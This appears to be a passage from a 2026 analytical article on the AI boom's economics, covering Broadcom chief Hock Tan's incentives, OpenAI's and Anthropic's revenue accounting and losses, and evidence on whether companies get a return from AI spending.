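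On 2 September, Broadcom beat analysts' estimates again, by 0.5% on revenue and 2.5% on adjusted earnings per share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). This time Tan raised the forecast for 2027, to $115 billion, and said AI revenue would double again in 2028. Some analysts on the call still found this conservative, and the shares slipped about 1% to around $360 in late trading. The larger September fall, on the 14th, came after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development and was unrelated to Broadcom's results.

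Broadcom's shares lost about a quarter of their value between the June and September results, while quarterly profit rose 41%. At $360 a share, the company's market value equalled about 33 years of profit at the current rate, down from 61. The shares were also slightly cheaper than at the end of October 2025, when they closed at $369.63, although quarterly AI revenue had grown about two and a half times since then.

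By the time Tan spoke in Singapore, investors had thus become much less extreme, at least about his own company. The June fall came within hours of a specific piece of news, for reasons an informed investor could follow, so it was not a matter of luck. Tan also helped set shareholders' extreme expectations by forecasting that AI revenue would grow more than tenfold in three years.

### What Tan stands to gain or lose

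Part of Tan's pay depends on the AI spending he questioned. The notice of Broadcom's annual meeting confirms that his share award of 3 September 2025 is tied to AI revenue. The board will use the company's best four consecutive quarters of AI revenue in financial years 2028 through 2030.

| AI revenue in the best four quarters | Shares Tan receives |
|---|---|
| $60 billion or less | none |
| $90 billion | 610,521 |
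| $105 billion | 1,221,042 |
| $120 billion or more | 1,831,563 |

Each extra $1 billion between $90 billion and $120 billion brings Tan about 40,700 more shares. He must stay until the end of the 2030 financial year to receive any shares, with a few exceptions such as death or dismissal without cause. The maximum award was worth $607 million when the board granted it.

Broadcom called these goals "formidable", and they were at the time, because it expected only about $20 billion of AI revenue for 2025. A year later Tan was forecasting $230 billion for 2028. Revenue could fall almost 50% short of that forecast and he would still receive every share, so the award gives him little reason to exaggerate demand on a panel in 2026. The main threat to the award is a slump so long that Broadcom doesn't have even one good year by 2030. A shortage of capital, among other things, could cause such a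 slump.

An older award, from October 2022, is worth far more and could bring Tan up to 10 million shares. It sets three targets for Broadcom's average share price over 20 trading days, and he earns a third of the shares for each target met, provided he stays until 31 October 2027. At $360 a share, the full award is worth $3.6 billion. In November 2025 it was on course to pay out in full. Early in 2026 Tan also held 908,474 shares outright or through a family trust, worth about $327 million at the same price.

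Every 1% fall in Broadcom's shares therefore cuts the value of the older award by roughly $36 million, if it pays out in full, so insulting AI investors was a poor way for Tan to make money quickly. He can't offset the loss by betting against the company, because Broadcom forbids its executives to hedge or short its shares. He has also agreed to hold the after-tax shares from that award until the end of the 2030 financial year.

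That makes the warning more credible, because people rarely invent bad news that costs them money. Tan is also well informed, since his largest customers tell him years ahead what they plan to build. He sat on Meta's board for two years, so he is one of the few people who have seen the boom as both a buyer and a seller. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported in April that he would leave when his term ended at Meta's annual meeting, and Meta said he would stay as an adviser on its custom chips.

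But Tan had reasons to give the warning even if he didn't fully believe it. After June, he could reasonably want shareholders to expect less, because modest expectations are easier to beat. His remark about capital, made to a bank's clients, also served as an appeal for more of it. Broadcom needs lenders to fund OpenAI and Anthropic, and already guarantees some of that borrowing. A chief executive in that position might well call money the main obstacle, and would probably believe it.

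Tan's forecast that computing power will stay scarce until 2029 or 2030 needs the most outside evidence, because it supports the $230 billion he has promised shareholders. His complaint that companies waste money on tokens is easier to believe, because their spending helps pay for Broadcom's chips and he would lose business if everyone took his advice.

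## OpenAI's $50 billion revenue rate and the question of profit

Tan cited OpenAI as an example of a lab whose profits can't be judged from its sales. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, but Osmonbekov and Deutscher both quote him as saying, "For now it's still losing money because they're spending a lot on training." Figures released after the panel confirm the loss, though training probably explains only part of it. The figures also make the growth that impressed Tan look less certain.

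### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On Thursday 8 October, four days before the panel, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue for September was approaching $50 billion. Many investors had expected a much higher figure. OpenAI had indicated almost $70 billion for the same month at a separate event, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

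The two figures mostly reflect two ways of counting the same sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI added its partners' share, and the press reported the total as OpenAI's revenue.

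OpenAI had therefore not lost any customers. In the same presentation it told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter. The Nasdaq still had its worst day since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 8%, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%. Broadcom lost 4%, about twice as much as on the day Tan spoke. Shares had already opened lower that morning, so the report can't explain the whole fall.

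Anyone who sold because they thought $20 billion of demand had vanished made the kind of mistake Tan complained about in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's version of his casino remark. But there were better reasons to sell. OpenAI can pay suppliers only with money it keeps, so the lower figure is the one that matters to Oracle or Broadcom. The lower figure also makes OpenAI look more expensive. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about 18 times $70 billion but 25 times $50 billion.

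Ordinary commissions are also too small to account for the whole gap. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. At that rate, $20 billion in commissions would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than the entire $70 billion. OpenAI's partners must keep a much larger share of some sales, unless the higher figure also included something else. Either way, $70 billion was a poor guide to how much OpenAI could spend.

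### A month's sales times twelve

Companies usually annualise revenue by multiplying one month's figure by twelve. OpenAI's $50 billion corresponds to about $4.17 billion in September. The calculation assumes that monthly revenue will stay the same for the next eleven months.

OpenAI had taken in much less than $50 billion by then. It began the year at an annualised $20 billion, or about $1.67 billion a month. If monthly revenue had risen in a straight line from there to $4.17 billion, it would have averaged about $2.9 billion, for a total of roughly $26 billion over nine months.

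Even that estimate is too high, because most of the growth came late. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If revenue climbed steadily from January's pace to the second quarter's average, the first quarter brought in about $5.6 billion. The nine-month total would then be about $22 billion, less than half the headline figure.

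Of the $28 billion difference, $12.5 billion is three further months at September's pace, which had not happened yet. The other $15 billion or so arises because OpenAI earned less in every earlier month than it did in September. (Revenue also differs a little from cash collected, since some customers pay in advance and others pay late.)

The choice of period affects the figure almost as much as the choice between gross and net. If OpenAI had multiplied its third-quarter revenue by four, it would have reported $40 billion instead of $50 billion, and both figures would have been honest. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's method as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of customers' usage. The projection is less reliable, because a company that pays by the token can cut its bill without cancelling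 anything. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Despite its faults, annualised revenue can show changes within a quarter that quarterly revenue doesn't. Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. But its annualised revenue had already passed $65 billion in July, and three months at that pace would have brought in about $16.3 billion. If the July figure was right, Anthropic's sales hardly grew in August and September.

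OpenAI's own growth then slowed. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that its annualised revenue was again roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's expectations, which suggests it had hoped for around $62 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, adds that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected, and that insiders blamed the weak launch of its GPT-6.2 model.

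The same figure disappointed investors twice, in October because OpenAI had previously counted revenue differently, and in December because the figure hadn't changed. Two flat months after such a strong quarter make the growth look less dependable than it did in October, though they don't refute Tan's view that the labs have a lot of room to grow.

### What OpenAI spends

Besides inference and training, a lab has to pay its staff and its partners. Payments to partners rise with sales, as inference costs do. Salaries are more like training costs, because the lab owes them regardless of sales.

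OpenAI expected to spend over $25 billion on training in 2026, Osmonbekov reports. It also pays staff partly in shares, worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Paying in shares uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' percentage ownership of the company.

Payments to partners are hard to separate from the cost of computing, because one company can be both partner and supplier. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

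OpenAI's losses have continued to grow in 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before items such as interest and tax. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares. Including that pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion, the figure given in some later coverage.

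金融界 points out that OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. That is progress, but total costs on the adjusted measure still rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. A company can improve its margin in this way for a long time without getting any closer to breaking even in dollars. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

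Tan blamed training for the losses, but a rough calculation suggests that it explains only part of them. OpenAI lost $21 billion on the adjusted measure over the second and third quarters together. If it spent $25 billion on training in 2026 at an even rate, half a year's training cost $12.5 billion, and without it OpenAI would still have lost about $8.5 billion. Training would account for the whole loss only if OpenAI spent on it at a rate of $42 billion a year. OpenAI may have spent more than planned, and the $25 billion may leave out smaller experiments that a lab could reasonably count as training. Still, Tan's explanation was probably too kind to OpenAI. It implies that the company makes money on its existing models and spends it on the next ones, which the published figures don't yet support.

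Cash burn, a different measure again, is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. It therefore includes equipment and computing power that the company pays for before using them, and excludes pay in shares. In December The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and forecast revenue of $105 billion for 2027, according to *OpenAI 料今年現金消耗達 450 億美元* (陳, 2026).

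The revenue forecast for 2027 is demanding because it requires OpenAI's sales to triple from about $35 billion in 2026, assuming they stay at their November pace through December. If monthly sales grew by the same dollar amount each month in 2027, OpenAI would have to end that year with annualised revenue of about $160 billion to meet the forecast. That is more than three times the level at which its revenue stalled.

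If revenue reached only $75 billion and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn about $70 billion instead of $40 billion. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, because serving fewer customers takes less inference.

OpenAI isn't about to run out of money, however. 박 reports that it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. Even if it had burned all of 2026's $45 billion in the last three months of the year, which it surely didn't, it could cover that and the 2027 forecast and have about $45 billion left. Its commitments to buy computing power will be a greater strain later. 박 puts them at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's total spending rate in the third quarter.

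### Anthropic's profit and what it leaves out

Anthropic is the best evidence that a frontier lab can make money. The Financial Times reported in September that its gross margin exceeded 80%, as Deutscher notes. That figure excluded training costs and the revenue Anthropic shares with partners. The company was also on track for a second straight quarter of positive adjusted operating income, which should include training costs.

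Anthropic then filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion on sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 11%, and cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
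| Annualised revenue | about $50 billion (September and November) | over $65 billion (July) | all costs; any later change in sales |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | $16.8 billion | all costs |
| Gross margin | no recent figure | above 80% | training, partners' shares, most staff |
| Adjusted operating income, third quarter | −$10.9 billion | about $1.8 billion | pay in shares |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion (2026 forecast) | $3.9 billion (first half of 2026) | bills that are not yet due |

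Anthropic's revenue figure includes the share its cloud partners keep, so it is not quite comparable with OpenAI's. In 2025, about half of Anthropic's revenue came through these partners, who kept about 16% of that half, or 8% of the total. Taking 8% off Anthropic's third-quarter sales leaves about $15.5 billion, still one and a half times OpenAI's.

These numbers also suggest how $100 of Anthropic's sales is divided. At a gross margin of 80%, inference and other direct costs account for $20. Partners receive $8, and the company keeps $11 as adjusted operating income, which leaves about $61 for training, salaries and everything else. The split is approximate because the figures come from different periods, but it shows how a lab can have the gross margin of a very good software company and still keep little of its revenue as operating income.

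Some doubted the 80% figure. Before the prospectus appeared, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%. Partner payments would reduce 80% only to 72%, so they can't explain most of the gap. Outsiders can tell roughly how much computing power a lab uses, but not as easily how much of it serves customers and how much trains models. If PitchBook counted some training as serving customers, its margin estimate would be too low.

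Adjusted operating income also leaves out pay in shares, and Mills warns that Anthropic's early profits largely came before it signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $441 billion of commitments and calls them a caveat to a thriving business. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, presumably by counting more of the contracts. Even the lower total equals more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Anthropic can meet these bills if it keeps growing quickly, but if growth slows, the profit of 2026 could disappear even if the company keeps all its customers.

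*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, apparently for the first half of 2026. The number is alarming but probably matters little. Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of the loss came from notes, a form of borrowing that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion with notes that convert into ten million shares, when each share is worth $100. If the shares rise to $900, the notes are worth $9 billion, and the company has to record an $8 billion loss because it owes its lenders something more valuable, even though no cash has left the business. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it, which would be impossible if it had lost $80 billion on operations.

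### Whether training is an investment or a running cost

How bad OpenAI's losses are depends partly on whether training a model is more like building a factory or doing research. A company spreads the cost of a factory over the years it will be useful, but American accounting rules generally make companies count research spending in full immediately. If a trained model is more like a factory, a growing lab is more profitable than its accounts show.

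Suppose a model costs $12 billion to train and then earns $2 billion a month after inference costs. If customers use it for a year, it brings in $24 billion, twice its training cost. But if the lab spends $30 billion that same year training a successor, it reports a loss of $6 billion. On this view, investors should welcome the loss, because every model could pay for itself even while the lab lost money each year, as long as each model cost much more than the last.

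Suppose a rival releases something better after five months and the customers leave. The model has earned only $10 billion, $2 billion less than it cost. The lab has to train another one immediately to win its customers back, so training is a necessary expense, like electricity. An investor who treated it as a one-off investment would expect profits that the lab won't make.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a model keeps its customers, and recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's sales stalled partly because GPT-6.2 disappointed users, and one early tester did not recommend it over a rival Anthropic model for coding. Forlini also reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share within weeks of its release. These cases suggest that models lose their appeal quickly. But Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's 2026 models, and its revenue still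 rose 45% in the third quarter. Companies that have built their software around a model may be slow to switch even when a better one appears.

Training is probably a running cost for as long as a lab wants to stay at the frontier. Part of the spending has lasting value, because some data and techniques carry over from one model to the next. But a lab that stopped training to show a profit would be relying on a product that its rivals were already overtaking. On that view, Anthropic's 11% is a better guide to the economics of the business than its 80%.

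The argument matters less for OpenAI than it seems to, because by the rough calculation above the company would still lose money even if investors ignored all its training costs.

### Picks and shovels

In his remark about "picks and shovels", Tan claims that a boom can't last if only the suppliers make money, and that the lasting value will probably go to the builders of frontier models. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

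Chip makers' revenue is a cost to their customers. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $26.8 billion in the third quarter. Comparing these figures directly is too harsh on the buyers, because chips last for years. If they last five years, buyers need to recover only about $6 billion a quarter from one quarter's purchases. But they keep buying chips, and after five years at this rate they would need to recover the full $115.8 billion every quarter, before paying for buildings or electricity.

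The two labs don't have to cover all of that, because Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve search, advertising and other businesses that already make money. Even so, the suppliers are earning far more profit than the labs. Broadcom made a net profit of $13.1 billion in its most recent quarter. Over a mostly later period, Anthropic's small operating profit and OpenAI's large loss added up to a loss of about $9 billion, even without counting pay in shares.

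Tan gives no date, though, and a boom can last a long time before the buyers make a profit. The two labs had about $260 billion in cash between them. Chan adds that chip makers increasingly finance the labs that buy from them, in what look like circular deals. While this lasts, chip sales can keep rising even if the labs' customers don't pay enough to justify those sales.

Two weeks after the panel, analysts speaking to The Business Times gave the metaphor a slightly different meaning. In *‘You buy more picks and shovels because you keep hitting gold’* (Lim, 2026), they say the boom depends on workable uses and real gains in productivity. That puts the gold with the companies that use AI, while Tan expected to find most of it with the labs.

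Tan's second claim has some support. Anthropic made an operating profit while still training new models, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. The valuation is weaker evidence than the profit, since it reflects the hopes of the same kind of investors who Tan said had no clue. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify even a $965 billion valuation, which is five to seven times the third quarter's pace. Tan also has an interest in the claim, because he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become Broadcom's largest customers for custom chips.

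The main problem with the claim is that a lab can create a great deal of value and keep very little of it. Chan, who works in venture capital, says that his team used AI coding tools to build its own deal-tracking software, although none of them is a software engineer. A year earlier, this would have required a six-figure contract with a vendor. AI took business from a software company, as Tan predicted, but Chan's firm kept most of the money it would have paid the vendor rather than spending it on AI.

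Labs could charge more for such work if customers had no alternatives, but competition is currently pushing prices down. OpenAI won back customers in the third quarter partly through what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts, and in December Amazon released Ergo, an open model that anyone can download. Anthropic's 11% margin leaves it little room to lower prices. If it cut them by an eighth without selling more, it would lose all its adjusted operating profit.

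## Companies that pay for AI without a measurable return

Labs can keep raising their sales only if their customers think AI is worth its price, and Hock Tan doubts that most companies have good reason to think so. Tan and Tan quote him as saying that most companies "cannot find any return on investment". These companies have adopted AI in some form, but he called their uses of generative AI, which produces text and code, "subtle" and said they did not necessarily raise productivity.

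In his arcade comparison, Tan described a child who spends $10 within ten minutes, and he said the same was happening "in enterprises today". He also complained that the child learns nothing, which matters more than the lost money because $10 would be cheap for a useful lesson.

Tan had sounded more cheerful in an earlier Bloomberg interview, apparently the one he gave in June. He said one very senior engineer could now produce in a week an application design that had taken ten engineers, each paid $300,000 a year, three months. He called the return "still pretty compelling", according to *Hock Tan on AI productivity* on the transcript site CEOInterviews. The ten engineers would cost $750,000 for three months. A senior engineer paid twice their salary would cost about $11,500 for a week, so the company could spend several hundred thousand dollars on tokens and still save money.

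The two remarks are compatible, since Tan's October remark was about most companies and Broadcom is full of engineers. But the June example was a rough illustration of a task that suits AI well, and a design is only part of a finished application.

### What "no return" could mean

A company that can't find a return on its AI spending may have none, may have one it hasn't measured, or may be paying now for one that will come later. Tan's words fit all three cases, although a company should respond differently to each.

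If AI brings no return, a company that gave the tools to half its staff should see no difference between the two halves after a year or two, even among the most experienced users. If the return exists but companies haven't measured it, careful trials should find gains that don't appear in company accounts. If the return is late, companies that started early should be getting higher returns than those that started last year.

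Most of the evidence concerns productivity, or output per worker, but a company's return also depends on what it pays for the tool. A tool that makes an office worker 1% more productive is worth buying at $100 a year but not at $10,000.

### When tokens pay for themselves

Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each cost $15,000 a month and use $1,000 of tokens a month. The tokens add $100,000 to a monthly staff bill of $1.5 million. The company recovers that cost if the tokens free 6.7% of the engineers' time, about two hours and forty minutes of a 40-hour week, and the engineers use that time for tasks as valuable as the rest of their work.

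If the tokens free 10% of working time, the company gets $150,000 in value for the $100,000 it spends, a 50% return. If they free 5%, it gets $75,000 in value, a 25% loss.

Engineers may not use all the freed time well. If half of it goes to work that nobody needed, the tokens have to free 13.3% of the week to break even. Checking also takes time. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's advice to company directors, gives the example of a tool that saves 30 minutes but creates 20 minutes of checking, for a net saving of ten. At that rate, to free 6.7% of an engineer's time after checking, a tool has to save 20% before it.

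Most companies would also struggle to tell whether they had broken even. Engineers' output varies a lot from month to month, depending on what they are working on. Suppose a typical engineer's monthly output is 50% above or below the average, and the company gives tokens to 50 engineers and none to another 50. The groups' average output could then easily differ by 10% even if the tokens had no effect. To detect a true gain of 6.7% reliably within a month, the company would need about 900 engineers in each group. Following the same people for longer would help, but few companies do that or run trials that large. A manager could easily be earning 50% on the tokens or losing 25% without being able to tell which.

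### What companies report

Surveys from 2026 mostly show small effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. People Matters gives the share for productivity as 89%.

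British companies reported a slightly larger effect in a regular Bank of England survey. Heaton quotes the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, as putting the gain at around 0.5% over three years. Heaton illustrates this with a team that used to handle 200 jobs a month and now handles one more because of AI.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, then subtracted growth in employees from growth in revenue to get the growth in revenue per worker implied by the executives' answers.

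| Who answered | Effect of AI on productivity so far | Effect they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | none at 89% of firms over three years | +1.4% over the next three years |
| British firms | about +0.5% over three years | +0.9 percentage points a year for three years |
| American finance executives | +0.6% in 2025 | +1.8% in 2026 |

These surveys are less independent than they look. Yotzov and one other member of the team work at the Bank of England, which draws on the team's survey, according to Heaton. Brent Meyer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta worked on both the international survey and the American one. All the figures are also executives' estimates, and few executives can have had a proper comparison to base them on.

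Still, one would expect small effects from the way most companies use AI. The executives in the international survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI made them 25% more productive in those hours, it would add less than 1% to a 40-hour week. In Germany, only 7% of companies use generative AI on a large scale, while 68% use it or plan to by the end of the year, according to a central bank survey reported in EconoTimes' *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says* (2026). Economists who spoke to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November called AI use "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

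Shallow use is also cheap, so a tiny gain can be a decent return. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. In an invented example, a firm has revenue of $200,000 per worker and keeps 30% of any extra revenue after costs. A productivity gain of 0.6% would bring in $1,200 per worker, of which the firm would keep $360, about what the median small firm expected to spend. A gain of 1.8% would leave it with $1,080, three or four times the outlay. This calculation ignores the hours staff spend learning the tools, which could easily cost more than the subscriptions. Still, if Tan meant that no return exists, his statement that most companies cannot find "any" return looks too strong.

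The evidence supports Tan better on heavy spending. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI gained more than firms that didn't, but that spending more made only a modest difference. If so, the first subscriptions may pay for themselves while much of the later spending on tokens doesn't. It's also hard to judge the return on the average dollar spent on AI from a survey that counts each company once. The median small firm in the American survey expected to spend $12,500 in 2026, while about 30% of large firms planned to spend over $1 million, and labs earn far more from companies like those.

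### Why workers and accounts disagree

Other surveys appear much more favourable. The Next Web reports that at least three-quarters of businesses that adopt AI name productivity as a benefit, though only about 12% have seen higher revenue. *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in a European Central Bank survey in June, 56% of euro-area workers who used AI said they completed more work and 47% said it improved quality.

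The findings disagree partly because the questions differed. A worker who uses AI to finish a report an hour early has benefited, but the company gains financially only if the worker spends that hour on something it can sell or if it needs fewer people. When European workers said their output hadn't risen, they most often gave extra time spent on review as the reason, as in Heaton's example.

When researchers asked the American finance executives directly about output per worker, the executives put AI's effect in 2025 at about 1.7% in small firms and 2.1% in large ones. Their answers on revenue and employees implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects gains that had not reached revenue yet, along with improvements in quality that revenue doesn't capture. The executives may also have been too optimistic.

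A 2025 trial gives some reason to suspect that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on open-source software they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Critics pointed out that 16 people is a small sample, that AI helps least with code a programmer knows well, and that most of them had little practice with the tool. The trial is also out of date as a measure of AI's abilities. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first trial now seemed about 18% faster with newer tools. The margin of error included no effect, but METR thought its estimate was probably too low, because many programmers now avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without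 AI. The finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better, and it matters for any survey that asks people how much AI has helped them.

Larger trials found gains even with older tools. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour, and beginners improved the most. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments on nearly 4,900 programmers at large companies and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

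These gains are far above the 6.7% in the example, but they are smaller when averaged over a whole company. If a tenth of the staff use AI for a fifth of their working time and are 25% more productive while they do, the company's output rises by 0.5%, which happens to be the British figure. So the trials and the surveys can both be right, and together they make it more likely that many companies have a return too small or too scattered to show up in their accounts.

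### Uber's token budget

Early in 2026 some companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Uber ranked its teams on a leaderboard by their use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, spread among roughly 5,000 engineers and that heavy users ran up bills of $2,000 a month.

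Uber could afford this. If all 5,000 engineers had spent as much as the heavy users, the bill would have been $30 million a quarter, about 3% of the $951 million Uber spent on research and development in the first three months of the year. But Uber had difficulty showing what it got for the money. Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said in May that it was very hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with, for instance, 25% more useful features for customers, and that the link was "not there yet".

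Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). An engineer who reaches the limit on two tools every month costs the company $36,000 a year in tokens. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code* (2026), a summary of an essay by the programmer Simon Willison, puts this at 11% of the median pay of an Uber engineer, which is about $330,000. Macdonald's 25% would therefore have been more than twice what Uber needed to break even on pay alone. He said he couldn't show that the features were there, which leaves open whether they were, so Uber is a clear case of a company that hasn't measured its return.

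By August Uber sounded more positive about its AI spending. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools and that the cost per token had fallen, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Uber had changed its tools' default model, reused stored parts of earlier requests instead of paying to process them again, and let engineers see what they were spending. Naga said the savings had not come from restricting access, although Uber had recently introduced spending limits. He did not say whether Uber was using more computing than before. Cheaper tokens lower the break-even point, but Naga gave no new evidence about what the engineers produced with them.

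Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May. According to Angelo, it was moving its engineers to its own product, GitHub Copilot CLI. That looks more like switching products than giving up on AI, but Anthropic loses the sales either way.

Many other companies were asking Macdonald's question by the summer. *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs* (Martindale, 2026) describes leaked audio from a consulting firm in which a speaker says that leaders still ask whether they are getting value for their spending. In July, *Rising AI bills push Singapore companies to chase ROI over ‘tokenmaxxing’* (Young, 2026) reported that companies in Singapore were moving beyond experiments and demanding clearer returns. Some of Tan's listeners in October had probably already stopped spending in the way he described.

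Their bills had risen even though tokens had become much cheaper. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while companies' use of them grew by 450%. A company that followed both trends would have paid 2.75 times as much, for five and a half times as many tokens at half the price. Economists call such a rise in use the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. The extra use isn't necessarily wasteful, since it makes sense to do more of something when it gets cheaper.

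### Experiments and the wait for results

A good reply to Tan's arcade comparison is that companies can't know where AI pays until they try it. Most experiments fail, but a few successes can pay for the rest. Suppose a company runs ten pilot projects at $100,000 each. Nine achieve nothing, and one saves $500,000 a year for three years. The company has spent $1 million and saved $1.5 million, a 50% return.

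For that reason, the best-known statistic about failed AI projects is weaker evidence than people often assume. In July 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 95% of AI pilots had brought no measurable return. According to a news report on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, the sample was 300 publicly disclosed projects, part of $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. Critics objected that the researchers also relied on a few dozen interviews and a small survey. They also objected that a project counted as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit within about six months, so one that saved time without anyone recording it, or that paid off in its second year, counted as a failure. The figure also describes the tools of 2024 and early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the returns companies get now.

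The same news report presents DBS, the host of Hock Tan's panel, as a bank that benefits from AI. Tan Su Shan credited AI with helping deposits grow faster than competitors'. But the bank did not separate its spending on generative AI from other spending, so outsiders can't calculate its return on generative AI, however large the benefits.

Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. Growth in American output per hour rose to roughly 3% a year only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). That was about ten years after Solow's remark and decades after large companies bought their first computers. Electricity took even longer.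 *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, showed that American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

A company that adopts a new technology spends money and staff time on training, testing and changing how people work. Those costs count at once, but the extra output comes later, so measured productivity usually stays flat or dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Andrew Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in May that the gains from AI may take time and depend on further innovation around it.

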